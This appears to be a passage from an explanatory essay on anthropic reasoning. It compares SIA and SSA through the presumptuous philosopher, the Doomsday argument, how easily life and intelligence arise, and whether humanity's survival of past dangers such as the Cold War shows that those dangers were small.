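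They were replying to the physicist Ken Olum, who accepts the conclusion. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, agrees that the philosopher is right if the theories were equally likely beforehand, but suggests they may not have been. If a stranger offers you $10 tomorrow for $1 today, you will probably refuse, and you would still refuse if he promised $10 million. You must therefore find his promise less credible the more he offers. Perhaps a theory's prior probability should likewise fall in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, which would cancel the philosopher's factor of a trillion.

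Bostrom and Ćirković answer that scientists prefer theories with few assumptions, not universes with little matter, and that cosmologists readily consider infinite universes. They also describe a second pair of theories, in which the universe is the same size but the density of observers differs, so a penalty for size makes no difference. In this version the philosopher bets $10,000 to win $1,000, loses, and gladly makes the same bet when the experiment is repeated.

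The extra observers make T2 more probable only if, for all the philosopher knows, he might be one of them. As Armstrong points out, if each universe contained exactly one presumptuous philosopher, he would have no reason to prefer the larger universe. He would be more likely to exist there, but less likely, by the same factor, to be the philosopher.

### Picked from a pool

A fact that is the same for everyone can still affect who ends up in a given situation, so being in that situation can be evidence about the fact. Olum describes an experimenter who has a large pool of volunteers in separate waiting rooms. She tosses a fair coin, picks ten volunteers at random if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, and puts them in numbered rooms. Each volunteer is a hundred times more likely to be picked on tails, so a volunteer who is picked should be 99 per cent confident of tails. If she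 then sees that her room number is between 1 and 10, her credence in tails should return to 1/2.

In Olum's other design, the experimenter has promised to include one particular volunteer whatever the coin does. Being picked therefore gives her no evidence about the coin, and a low room number makes her 99 per cent confident of heads. Olum thinks that coming into existence resembles the random design, because everyone in the rooms can reason in the same way, whereas a guarantee could cover at most ten of the thousand people in rooms on tails.

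This is a good argument against assuming that one's own existence was guaranteed, but it does not show that existence was a lottery. The volunteers the experimenter does not pick are real people who can notice that she passed them over, whereas there is no comparable group of people who failed to exist.

### A digit instead of a law

The pool example also works with a digit of pi in place of the coin. Everyone in the pool exists whatever the digit is, and the experimenter picks ten of them if the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit is even and a thousand if it is odd. A volunteer she picks should be 99 per cent confident that the digit is odd.

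Bostrom and Ćirković's example is harder to convert. We can extend it by supposing that physicists have settled on a single theory, under which there are 10<sup>24</sup> observers if the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi is even and 10<sup>36</sup> if it is odd. The philosopher then announces, without computing the digit, that it is a trillion times more likely to be odd than even.

SIA counts all possible observers, but if the digit is even, the extra observers are logically impossible, just as a largest prime number is. Armstrong defines SIA in terms of "all epistemically possible observers", which would naturally include anyone who might exist for all the philosopher knows. On this reading, until somebody computes the digit, the extra observers count and the odds are a trillion to one.

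A narrower reading leaves out anyone whose existence would be contradictory. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* makes this kind of exception when it concludes that under SIA a person should be certain that the universe is infinite, "barring logical contradiction". The philosopher cannot apply the exception directly, because he does not know which parity is contradictory. He can at most give each parity a credence of 1/2 and count observers separately within each, which leaves his credence in each at 1/2.

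A defender of SIA who counts the extra observers can treat digits, coins and laws of physics alike. She also avoids the strange shifts that arose when Beauty did not know which kind of coin the researchers had used. Olum similarly prefers uniformity, and groups a computer's pseudo-random numbers, which follow from a fixed calculation, with coins that have landed but nobody has looked at.

The problem is that the philosopher will distrust arithmetic. Suppose a computer that makes one mistake in a million runs calculates that the digit is even. He will still give odds of a million to one that it is odd, and conclude that the computer made a mistake. A second, independent calculation with the same result would bring him to 50/50, and only a third would convince him. Olum's defense doesn't help him either. Theories that describe enormous universes may deserve low probabilities, but here the same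 theory covers both parities, and a digit is no less likely to be odd because more people would then exist.

If the defender leaves out the extra observers instead, she needs a clear distinction between physical and mathematical ignorance. Physicists often cannot tell which kind a question involves. A constant of nature that looks arbitrary today might turn out to follow from a deeper theory. In the original story, mathematicians might one day prove that T1 was inconsistent, in which case the philosopher had been unsure about mathematics. Whether his trillion-to-one odds were justified would then depend on a proof that nobody had found when he gave them.

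A critic of SIA should object as strongly when the philosopher bets on a law of physics as when he bets on a digit. In both stories he assumes that a person who exists has won something like a draw, and that assumption is the doubtful step. The bet on a digit may seem more absurd, but nobody finds it absurd that a volunteer from the pool can learn about a digit in much the same way.

### The Doomsday argument

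SSA does not give the philosopher's odds, because he was certain to find himself among the actual observers on either theory. But it gives equally extreme odds in the other direction once people know how early they live. The standard example is the Doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter originated and the philosopher John Leslie developed.

Suppose that a species will have either 1 billion members or 1 trillion, and that one of them knows she is the 500 millionth to be born. Under SSA, with the whole species as her reference class, she had a one-in-a-billion chance of that birth rank if the total is 1 billion, and a one-in-a-trillion chance if it is 1 trillion. Her rank is 1,000 times more likely if the total is the smaller one. If she started with even odds, she should now be 99.9 per cent sure that her species will die out early. Even if she started only 1 per cent sure,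 she should now be about 91 per cent sure.

More than 60 billion humans have already been born, so versions about our own species use larger totals. Olum compares 200 billion with 200 trillion, and Schwarz's *Reasoning about doom* discusses a version by Bostrom with 100 billion and 100 trillion. The ratio is again 1,000 in both.

SIA cancels the effect exactly. Before the 500-millionth member considers her rank, SIA multiplies the odds of the larger total by 1,000, because 1,000 times as many observers would exist. Her rank then divides those odds by 1,000, returning them to their original value. The two factors cancel because her species has exactly one 500-millionth member whichever total is right.

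In *Is Many Likelier than Few?* (2001), Ćirković found no compelling reason to accept SIA apart from this cancellation. That seems too harsh, since Elga's argument for 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem has nothing to do with extinction. Katja Grace's *The unpresumptuous philosopher* connects the two debates. If Beauty wakes a huge number of times after tails, a thirder is in virtually the same position as the presumptuous philosopher.

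Bostrom and Ćirković themselves reject both SIA and the Doomsday argument, relying on Bostrom's changeable reference classes.

### Doomsday with a digit

The argument extends to a species that will have 1 billion members if a particular digit of pi is even and 1 trillion if it is odd. Under SSA, the 500-millionth member should be 99.9 per cent sure that the digit is even. SSA gives the probability of her rank for each parity, so she does not have to count merely possible observers.

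| Rule | Credence in "even" before she learns her rank | Credence in "even" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1,000/1,001 |
| SIA, counting everyone who might exist for all she knows | 1/1,001 | 1/2 |
| SIA, counting only logically possible observers | 1/2 | 1,000/1,001 |

The last row is awkward for anyone who adopted SIA to escape the Doomsday argument. If she leaves out impossible observers, she avoids extreme confidence about the digit before she knows her rank. But she also loses the factor of 1,000 that would have cancelled the effect of learning her rank.

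Under SSA, it matters a lot whether the fact is the same everywhere. Suppose that a quantum coin fixes the total and that many-worlds is true. Then both totals are actual, and each branch has one 500-millionth member, so her credence in the smaller total is 1/2. Olum finds it strange that the danger of extinction should depend on the interpretation of quantum mechanics, or on the existence of aliens. If the universe contains many civilisations, some brief and some long-lived, most observers belong to the long-lived ones, and this cancels the Doomsday argument however far away the aliens are. But if one digit fixed the same total for every civilisation, the argument would work again, because each birth rank would still be 1,000 times rarer among observers if the total were 1 trillion.

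SSA also seems to give people influence over things they cannot reach. Olum imagines that a nearby star has a 90 per cent chance of exploding without killing everyone, and that humans firmly resolve to colonise space if it does. If the colonies would multiply the total number of humans by 1,000, SSA changes the odds from 9 to 1 in favour of an explosion to about 111 to 1 against. This happens even if the star has already exploded and its light has not yet reached Earth. Bostrom denies that people would really control the star. They plainly could not control a digit of pi, yet if they resolved to colonise space only if some digit was odd, SSA would make them almost sure that it was even.

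Armstrong suggests that an apparent fear of doom may come from a person's values. He imagines someone who wants to maximise average welfare and can choose between two coupons. One pays £1 if humanity survives to reach the larger of two possible total populations, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated event of the same probability occurs. A pound raises the average more in a small population, so she prefers the unrelated coupon. If the possible totals are 1 billion and 1 trillion people and each event has a probability of 1/2, she values that coupon about 500 times as much. She can have this preference without thinking survival any less likely, and she cannot learn from it how likely extinction is.

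### How easily life begins

The chance that life arises on a suitable planet depends on chemistry, so it too is the same everywhere. It bears on the Great Filter, the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever keeps advanced civilisations rare. If life hardly ever begins, the filter may be behind us, but if life begins easily, the filter is more likely to be ahead.

In *Anthropics made easy?* (2018), Armstrong calculated how our existence bears on this chance, which he called *x*. He took the evidence to be that a being just like oneself exists somewhere in the universe. If the universe is so small that only one place resembles the solar system, this evidence has probability *x*, so it favours high values of *x* in proportion to their size. In an infinite universe, someone like us is certain to exist for any *x* above zero, so our existence is no evidence about *x*.

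In the cases in between, with *n* independent places like ours, the chance that life like ours arises in at least one is 1 − (1 − *x*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Suppose *x* is either one in ten ("easy") or one in a million ("hard"), and we start with even odds.

| Places like the solar system | Chance that someone like us exists, if life is easy | Chance if life is hard | Resulting odds that life is easy |
|---|---|---|---|
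| 1 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 100,000 to 1 |
| 1 million | Almost 1 | 0.63 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 100 million | Almost 1 | Almost 1 | About even |
| Infinitely many | 1 | 1 | Even |

SIA uses the expected number of such beings instead, so it gives 100,000 to 1 for any finite number of places.

On Armstrong's method, what we should believe about chemistry on Earth depends on how many similar planets there are in regions nobody will ever see. This odd result comes from his choice of evidence, not from mistaking a fact that is the same everywhere for a fact about location. His evidence is that "someone like us exists", which is nearly certain in a large universe even if life is unlikely to arise on any given planet.

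Armstrong later marked this part of the post obsolete. Readers had pointed out that he had rediscovered Neal's method, and in *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* he described a problem with it. In a version of his example with round numbers, a coin toss produces 1,000 copies of a woman on heads and 1 million on tails. The copies start with identical experiences, which then diverge at random. At first, someone with her exact experience is certain to exist either way, so each copy gives tails a probability of 1/2. Eventually the experiences vary so much that any particular one is unlikely to occur even among a million copies. Hers is then about 1,000 times more likely to occur on tails, so her credence in tails rises to 99.9 per cent, a change she could have predicted from the start.

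He also found faults in SIA and SSA, and returned to his view that such questions call for a theory of choice instead of probabilities. His replacement, *Anthropics and Fermi*, scores observers on the accuracy of their guesses about alien life. As with Beauty's coupons, maximising the average score gives the same answers as SSA, and maximising the total gives the same answers as SIA. Armstrong thinks neither aim is better. One commenter was unsatisfied because people also want to know what they will observe, and a theory of choice does not fully answer that.

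### What evolution shows about building intelligence

The roboticist Hans Moravec, the philosopher David Chalmers and others have argued that engineers should be able to create human-level intelligence because blind evolution managed it. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom examine the objection that, however hard it is for intelligence to evolve, everyone who wonders about this will find that it evolved on their own planet. Shulman and Bostrom compare the hypothesis that intelligence arises on most planets that have life with the hypothesis that it arises on only 1 in 10<sup>1000</sup> of them.

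Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence favours neither hypothesis, since every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. Under SIA, our existence favours easy intelligence by 10<sup>1000</sup> to 1. Even if all other evidence favoured hard intelligence by 10<sup>24</sup> to 1, the odds would still be 10<sup>976</sup> to 1 for easy intelligence.

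SIA's conclusion changes somewhat when we include more of what we know. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and we see no aliens. If intelligence evolved very easily, it would usually appear sooner, and an older civilisation might have colonised the Earth before we evolved. SIA therefore favours the hypothesis that intelligence is moderately hard to evolve. It also favours placing the Great Filter after the evolution of intelligence, because many more civilisations like ours can exist if they later destroy themselves or cannot travel between stars. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion from the idea that life spreads between planetary systems. A universe where this happens has more observers, and the origin of life is then less likely to be the filter.

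Even so, SIA does not always favour theories on which life is common. A commenter on *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* compares a theory on which only the Earth can have life, and is certain to have it, with one on which every planet has a 50 per cent chance of life. SIA favours the first theory by two to one, because it makes beings in exactly our situation twice as likely. To get from "our existence was likely" to "life is common", we also need to assume that the Earth is not special.

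Anyone who prefers SSA has to look for evidence in the evolutionary record, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest traits that our existence did not require. Suppose echolocation arises on either 1 per cent or 100 per cent of planets with observers like us. We could have evolved without bats, so finding echolocation here favours the higher figure by 100 to 1. Intelligence in distant relatives is evidence of the same kind. Our last common ancestor with the octopus was a wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also developed complex nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants developed impressive intelligence separately too.

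These cases count against some, but not all, of the ways intelligence might be hard to evolve. The wormlike ancestor already had a nervous system, which evolved only once on Earth, and the ancestor may have had other rare advantages that we cannot see. No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence, although humans may have prevented that by filling the niche first. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under SSA the evidence raises the probability that engineers can build intelligence, but is still consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve.

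They also note that the difficulty depends partly on the space of possible algorithms, including whether small improvements lead step by step to intelligence. Facts about algorithms are mathematical, so their example raises the same question as the digit of pi. If mathematics alone makes workable designs rare, a world where they are common is impossible. A defender of SIA who excludes impossible observers therefore cannot use that world's population as evidence. She could still apply SIA to the empirical part of the question, such as how often planets have suitable conditions, but she would first have to separate it from the mathematical part.

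Engineers' progress is now much more direct evidence about how hard intelligence is to build. It is weaker evidence about how often intelligence evolves, because engineers can copy ideas from brains and avoid many of evolution's dead ends.

### Accepting the odds or rejecting the lottery

Some supporters of SIA accept the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion as the least bad option. They point out that SSA leads to equally extreme odds, even about a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, if the result will determine how many people come later. They also think it unfair to imagine the philosopher losing his bets. If SIA is correct, he will almost certainly win, so imagining that he loses is like imagining that somebody bets against a single lottery ticket and it wins.

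Doubt about SIA also makes the conclusion less alarming. Suppose the philosopher has 90 per cent credence in SIA and would otherwise consider T1 and T2 equally likely. His credence in T1 is then about 0.1 × 1/2, or 5 per cent, which gives him good reason to want the experiment.

SIA's implications for infinite universes are harder to accept. As Shulman and Bostrom note, if someone gives any credence to a world with infinitely many observers like her, SIA makes her certain that she is in such a world. She can then no longer compare theories by counting observers, because an infinite universe would contain infinitely many beings like us whether life arises easily or not. The odds of 100,000 to 1 in favour of easy life no longer follow, and it is unclear what should replace them.

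Other critics deny that a person is in any sense a random sample from a set of observers. Bostrom and Ćirković agree that no physical process distributes observers at random, and treat SSA as shorthand for a set of recommended credences. But the critics can still ask what makes those credences correct if no sampling took place. Adlam's objection to equal credences for Dr Evil and his duplicate also applies here.

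An example from the physicist Sean Carroll seems to support the critics. In one theory, 10 trillion intelligent lizards live on a planet orbiting the star Tau Ceti, and in another, nobody lives there. If we are random samples of all observers, then under the first theory we would probably be lizards. Our being human would then be strong evidence that the lizards don't exist, even though nobody has looked for them.

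Schwarz replies in *Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures* that the theory about the lizards already includes information about where we are. We use the name "Tau Ceti" for a star that is somewhere else, so a theory that puts trillions of lizards there does not imply that we are likely to be among them. The same reply seems to weaken the Doomsday argument, since "a trillion people will live after us" also places those people somewhere other than here. Supporters of the argument would have to insist that we assign our initial probabilities to descriptions of history that do not mention our place in it, which is a substantial assumption that does not follow from a person's birth rank.

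The critics still have to explain why we should not believe that we are Boltzmann brains, and the easiest way is to assume that we are typical observers. But they can assume this about our place within a given universe and still reject the philosopher's comparison between universes. The experimenter's procedure in Olum's pool determines how likely each volunteer was to be picked, but we know of no procedure that determines how likely a person was to exist under a given theory of physics. The philosopher's odds of a trillion to one are therefore no more secure than his assumption that existing is like being picked.

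## Does surviving past dangers show that they were small?

Humanity survived the eruption of the Toba volcano in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, which may have left only about 1,000 people alive. It also survived the four decades of the twentieth century that the United States and the Soviet Union spent ready to fight a nuclear war. Some researchers doubt that survival shows these dangers were smaller than they looked. They argue that survivors underestimate a danger because its worst outcomes leave no observers, a problem they call the anthropic shadow.

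### Disasters that leave no record

In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom mainly discuss natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Scientists often estimate how frequent these are by counting the traces of past ones. But we could never find traces of an asteroid 100 km across that hit the Earth in the last million years, because we would not be here if one had. They argue that the lack of such a crater therefore does not show that such impacts are improbable.

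Their simplest model, which Ćirković had already used in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), describes one possible catastrophe. It has a probability *P* of happening in some past period, and humans have a probability *Q* of surviving it if it does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it happened, given that we exist, is

*PQ* ÷ (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, this comes to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or 1/11. The real probability is 5.5 times as large. Ćirković and his co-authors call this ratio the overconfidence parameter, and it grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. They conclude that for events certain to kill everyone, we "should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

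### Two questions about the Cold War

People often apply the same idea to nuclear war. They argue that our survival is no evidence about how likely the Cold War was to kill everyone, because we could not have observed a Cold War that did. Even if the standoff would have ended in extinction 99 times out of 100, we would still find ourselves in a history where it did not.

We don't know how dangerous the standoff was, given the weapons, the commanders and the safeguards, and we don't know which possible history we are in. The danger is an empirical fact rather than a mathematical one, but it was the same in the histories where humanity was lucky as in those where it was not. Which history we are in is a question about location if they all exist, as they would under many-worlds, and an ordinary question about what happened if only one does.

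Anyone who can ask whether past dangers were small is in a surviving history, however great the dangers were. This is a fact about where we are, but people who make the popular argument treat it as a fact about the danger. They conclude that being in a surviving history is no evidence about how many histories survived.

Armstrong, in *Anthropics made easy?*, traces the mistake to two probabilities that sound alike. The probability that humanity survived, given that we are having this conversation, is 1 whether the Cold War was safe or dangerous. But we want to know the probability that it was safe, given that humanity survived:

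P(safe | survival) = P(safe) × P(survival | safe) ÷ P(survival).

Survival is more likely if the Cold War was safe than overall, so the right-hand side is larger than P(safe). Survival is therefore evidence of safety. Armstrong informally asked seven people this question at or around Effective Altruism Global, a conference whose participants often discuss human extinction, and five got it wrong. He admits that he had not seen the point himself until a few months earlier.

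A person who is having the conversation already knows that she survived, so she can't learn it again. But the conversation is then itself evidence of safety. She should count that evidence once, and the popular argument leaves it out.

### Ninety to one

We can check this with SSA and SIA. Suppose that a cold war has a 99 per cent chance of causing extinction if the underlying danger is high and a 10 per cent chance if it is low. A cold war may also never happen. That makes four kinds of world, and we give each a probability of 1/4:

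- high danger, with a cold war
- low danger, with a cold war
- high danger, without a cold war
- low danger, without a cold war.

Each world has one inhabited planet. A billion people live before the time of the war, and another billion live after it unless the war kills everyone.

Someone living after a cold war can rule out both kinds of world that had no cold war, and every history that ended in extinction. Either the danger was high and humanity survived anyway (prior probability 1/4 × 1% = 0.25%), or the danger was low and humanity survived (prior probability 1/4 × 90% = 22.5%).

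Under SSA, she multiplies each figure by the share of people in that history who live after the war, which is one half in both. Under SIA, she multiplies each by the number of such people, which is a billion in both. Either way, the odds that the danger was low are 22.5 to 0.25, or 90 to 1. Her credence in high danger is about 1.1 per cent.

SSA and SIA give her different starting credences in high danger, but the same credence once she takes the survival into account. Under SSA she starts at 50 per cent. Under SIA she starts at 43.6 per cent, because high danger tends to mean fewer people. Her credence therefore changes slightly less under SIA.

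SSA and SIA agree at the end because the two remaining histories have the same total population. Suppose instead that a low-danger world eventually has 10 billion people, of whom 1 billion belong to the generation after the war, while a high-danger world that survives still has only 2 billion. Under SSA, a member of that generation weights low danger by 1/10 and high danger by 1/2, so the odds fall from 90 to 1 to 18 to 1. This is the Doomsday argument, and it only weakens the evidence from survival. Under SIA, the odds remain 90 to 1.

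The same reasoning applies if the danger depends on a logical fact instead of an empirical one. If a machine had set the chance of extinction at 99 per cent if a certain digit of pi was odd and 10 per cent if it was even, survivors who hadn't computed the digit should think it is even by the same odds of 90 to 1.

These odds don't mean that the Cold War was safe. Someone who was 99 per cent sure beforehand that the danger was high should still be about 52 per cent sure of it afterwards. Surviving once is also weak evidence for telling moderate dangers apart. It favours a 10 per cent risk over a 50 per cent risk by only 1.8 to 1.

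Repeated escapes are more informative than a single one. Someone might estimate that each of ten nuclear near misses, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, had a 25 per cent chance of leading to war. If those estimates were right and the risks were independent, the chance of avoiding war all ten times was less than 6 per cent. The simplest explanation is that the estimates were too high or that the near misses shared some safeguard.

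### What happened to the factor of 5.5

Ćirković and colleagues' formula seems to contradict the claim that survival is evidence of safety. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, finds no error in their arithmetic. The formula starts from a known *P* and gives the past that survivors should expect to find, whereas geologists know the past and want to estimate *P*.

A numerical example illustrates Thomas's reply. Suppose humanity has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving each supervolcanic eruption, and geologists are undecided whether the probability of an eruption in each period is 1/2 or 1/11. They look back over eleven periods and find exactly one eruption.

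- The chance of surviving all eleven periods is about 39 per cent at the lower rate but only 0.14 per cent at the higher one. Survival favours the lower rate by about 281 to 1.
- Among histories that survive, exactly one eruption is more common at the higher rate (39 per cent) than at the lower one (10 per cent). The count therefore favours the higher rate by about 3.9 to 1.
- Together, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1.

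Getting one head in eleven coin tosses would also favour a 1/11 chance of heads over a 1/2 chance by 72 to 1. The deadliness of eruptions doesn't affect this ratio because, once we know there was one eruption, the chance that humanity survived it is 1/10 at either rate. We would conclude that eruptions are 5.5 times as likely as they look only if we used the number of eruptions and ignored the fact that humanity survived. Thomas calls this a form of base-rate neglect, the mistake a doctor makes by reading a test result without considering how common the disease is.

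The intuition behind the anthropic shadow may come from cases like fishing. A woman whose net has six-inch holes catches only large fish, so her catch is no evidence about how many small fish are in the pond. But suppose she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in that pond. The large holes are then good evidence that there are no small fish, even though she could not have caught any. This is because the size of the holes depends on which fish are in the pond. Survival resembles this second net because it depends on how large the danger was.

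Thomas also imagines a Martian called Jill, whose people face no risk of extinction and who studies the Earth's history from Mars. She could have discovered that the Earth was dead, so nobody would object if she treated its survival as evidence that eruptions there are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything that she knows about both planets. The only difference is that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill". It is hard to see how that difference could be evidence about the rate of eruptions on Earth, which is the same for both of them, so if Jill should think the rate is low, Jack should too.

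Ćirković and colleagues' own extended model supports the same conclusion. It has several periods, an unknown chance of a disaster in each, and an unknown chance that a disaster is fatal, with every combination of the two chances equally likely at first. An observer who finds no disasters in four periods should lower her average estimate of the chance of a disaster from 1/2 to 1/6. Ćirković and colleagues remark only that she has no information about how deadly disasters are. This is correct, since she hasn't seen one, but she has learned that disasters are probably uncommon.

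### A collider that keeps breaking down

Particle physics provides the extreme case, in which *Q* is zero. Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) opened near Geneva, some people feared that its collisions would create a black hole, a form of matter that converts everything it touches into more of itself, or a bubble of altered vacuum that would destroy the Earth and much else. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had given a reason to think accelerators were safe. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years at energies far above those any accelerator could reach, and both are still here.

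Ćirković and colleagues reject this argument because we could not have observed the Earth's destruction. By Thomas's reasoning the argument is sound, because a planet is much more likely to last 4.5 billion years if such collisions are harmless. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out another reason for caution. Particles from a cosmic-ray collision keep moving at nearly the speed of light, while those from a collider's two opposing beams can come to rest inside the Earth. This difference between the collider and nature is a concern whether or not our survival biases the evidence.

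Turchin (2022) recounts in *A Pin and a Balloon* that people suggested in 2008 that the collider's repeated failures before launch might be due to the anthropic shadow. If a working collider would destroy the world, only people whose collider had failed would be alive to discuss it, so each failure might have been a sign of danger.

Suppose the collider has a 1 in 10 chance of breaking down for ordinary reasons, and that either it is harmless or it kills everyone as soon as it works. Survivors are certain to see a breakdown if the collider is deadly but have only a 1 in 10 chance of seeing one if it is harmless, which favours "deadly" by 10 to 1. But survival is certain if the collider is harmless and has only a 1 in 10 chance if it is deadly, which favours "harmless" by 10 to 1. These cancel exactly, because the probability of a breakdown with everyone alive is 1 in 10 in either case, so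 observing one is no evidence about the danger.

A hundred breakdowns in a row would be evidence of a cause such as sabotage, bad engineering or an unknown mechanism that protects the world from colliders. We should expect any such cause to continue, so we would have less reason to fear the next attempt. The LHC did start, and has run for years. Turchin accepts that this counts against a high chance of disaster, because if that chance were high, most scientists would find themselves living before the launch or just after it.

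### Betting on a deadly coin

Another objection to the anthropic shadow is that it is reflectively inconsistent, meaning that a person who reasons by it would choose not to if she could decide in advance how to reason.

Suppose a player watches repeated tosses of a coin with sides marked 0 and 1, and the first 1 kills her. She has a credence of 1/2 that the coin always lands on 0 and 1/2 that it is fair. Before each toss, she states a probability *p* that the coin will land on 1. Her friend then receives 1,000 × (1 − (*p* − *x*)²) cookies, where *x* is the result, even if the player dies. This rule rewards her for stating her honest credence, provided that it is accurate.

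She has now seen seven 0s. If she reasons by the anthropic shadow, she concludes that she has learned nothing, because she could not have seen anything else and lived. Her credence that the coin is fair is still 1/2, so she says 25 per cent. But before the game, she would have chosen to say 1/258 in this situation, or about 0.4 per cent, because a fair coin had only a 1 in 128 chance of getting her this far. Planning to say 25 per cent instead would leave her friend about 30 cookies worse off on average for that toss alone.

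The argument extends to other games. Suppose that players who would have died stay in the game but can never act again. Every policy has the same consequences as before, so the best policy is also the same. But now nobody leaves the game, so there is no missing group of players to correct for. If the best policy doesn't involve a shadow in this version, it doesn't involve one in the version with deaths either.

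In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Toby Crisford gives a shorter example with two guns. One fires 999 times out of 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, play Russian roulette and survive, and then have to play again. People who plan to keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time. People who plan to switch survive both about once in 1,000 games, because they are certain to face the dangerous gun in one of the rounds. Keeping your gun is therefore better, but you would have no reason to prefer it if surviving were no evidence about which gun you had.

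The argument about policies has limits. The player exists before the danger and can plan for it, but most people alive today were born after the worst crises of the Cold War, and nobody was there to plan for the asteroids. We can still ask what policy people alive today would have chosen in advance, but they need not accept that they should follow it.

What she should plan to say also depends on her aims. Suppose many-worlds is true and quantum events decide the tosses, so that some of her successors survive for as long as the game lasts. If she wants the highest total score across all branches, weighted in the usual way, she should still plan to say 1/258. If she cares only about the average score of the players still alive at the eighth toss, she should plan to say 25 per cent, and the shadow is then consistent. That aim is peculiar, though, because she would not care how many of her successors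 reached the eighth toss.

### Who counts as an observer?

Turchin is the most persistent defender of the anthropic shadow, but he accepts that SIA rules out extreme versions, such as a cosmic disaster that destroys most planets every 10,000 years. He thinks a weaker shadow remains, and that it matters because human activity might set off a disaster that is already overdue.

He imagines that 10,000 planets began with a 1 per cent chance of surviving and 10 began with no danger. About 100 of the dangerous planets and all 10 of the safe ones survive, so a survivor is ten times as likely to be on a dangerous planet as on a safe one. This is correct, but survival is still evidence of safety, since it reduces the odds of danger from 1,000:1 to 10:1. The example shows only that survival cannot outweigh very strong reasons to expect danger.

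Turchin also suggests that some risks come with every planet like ours. Impacts may have created the Moon and brought water to Earth, so perhaps no inhabited planet is free of dangerous asteroids. If so, a survivor has no safe planets to compare hers with. But she would believe in the danger because of what she knows about astronomy, and her survival would still be evidence about how large it is.

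His most important reply is that a person's reference class is the group of people who think about questions like this one, and she should regard herself as a random member of it. Hunter-gatherers and medieval writers don't belong to this group, and it had hardly any members before Carter proposed the anthropic principle in the 1970s. This answers the obvious objection that the shadow hardly applies to nuclear war because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. By Ćirković and colleagues' formula, a 90 per cent chance that humanity survives a war gives an overconfidence parameter of only about 1.06 when *P* is 0.5. Turchin replies that a war would have destroyed the large universities, so few survivors would have taken up anthropic reasoning.

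Even so, his reference class has now existed long enough to provide evidence. Turchin counts 48 years from Carter's proposal to the time of writing. If the median wait for a nuclear war were 10 years, the chance of lasting that long without one would have been less than 4 per cent. He concludes that a typical wait of 100 years is more plausible than one of 10.

Preserving the shadow is also not a good enough reason to choose a reference class. Crisford imagines a planet where catastrophes never kill anyone but sometimes turn the sky permanently from blue to green. After a million years the sky is still blue. If the inhabitants include only people under blue skies in their reference class, they can refuse to treat the colour as evidence about catastrophes, just as Turchin's class lets us disregard the Cold War. But nobody would think they should correct their records for a "green-sky shadow".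 Restricting the class to people whose evidence matches one's own also removes the usual reason for rejecting Boltzmann brains, as in the red and green rooms.

### When every history exists

Narrowing the reference class to people living after the war is not enough to produce the shadow. In a single world with a 99 per cent risk, there is only a 1 per cent chance that this class has any members. Someone who learns that it has members should still favour low danger by 90 to 1.

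The strongest case for the shadow combines a narrow class with a very large reality. Suppose that many-worlds is true, or that the universe contains an enormous number of planets like ours, and that the danger is the same on all of them. Some people are then certain to survive whether the danger is high or low, so "somebody survived" is no evidence at all. Whether there is still an update depends on the rule and the reference class:

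| Rule | Odds of low danger, one history | Odds of low danger, very many histories |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 90 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| SSA, everyone before and after the war | 90 to 1 | About 48 to 1 |
| SSA, only people after the war | 90 to 1 | Even |

SIA weights each hypothesis by the number of people in our situation, which is 90 times higher if the danger is low. SSA with the broad class uses the share of all people who live after the war, which is about 47 per cent if the danger is low and about 1 per cent if it is high. Under SSA with the narrow class, everyone lives after the war by definition, so the share is 100 per cent either way and her survival is no evidence about the danger. Neal's method depends only on whether someone with her exact memories exists, so it also gives even odds once there are enough histories to make that certain.

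An update therefore disappears under SSA only if there are so many histories that some survivors are practically guaranteed at every level of danger, and the reference class excludes everyone whose numbers do not depend on surviving. With only 100 histories, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one survives a 99 per cent risk, so even with the narrow class, survival favours low danger by about 1.6 to 1. If the broad class also contains a large population elsewhere that the war could not affect, the odds under SSA rise from 48 to 1 back towards 90 to 1.

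The fall from 90 to 48 begins as soon as there is a second planet. Lukas Finnveden worked through a case in which the risk is either 50 or 10 per cent, in a comment on Rose's post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), which introduced Thomas's paper to an online forum. With one planet, a survivor's credence in the higher risk is 35.7 per cent under both SSA and SIA. With two planets, it rises to 38.5 per cent under SSA but stays the same under SIA. Trammell replied in another comment that this is a remnant of the Doomsday argument, not a separate effect. Crisford reaches the same conclusion about large numbers of planets, and adds that it is unclear how to define the narrow class outside a toy model. The class would have to include aliens at "the same point in history" as us, which might mean that their planet, their life or their language is as old as ours.

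All of this assumes that the danger is the same in every history. If half the planets in the universe have high-danger cold wars and half have low-danger ones, then uncertainty about how dangerous our own war was is uncertainty about our location. For every survivor on a high-danger planet there are 90 on low-danger planets, so even someone who uses SSA with the narrow class should favour low danger by 90 to 1. The shadow can appear only when the danger is the same for everyone, because only then can every survivor in existence have lived through a high-danger war.

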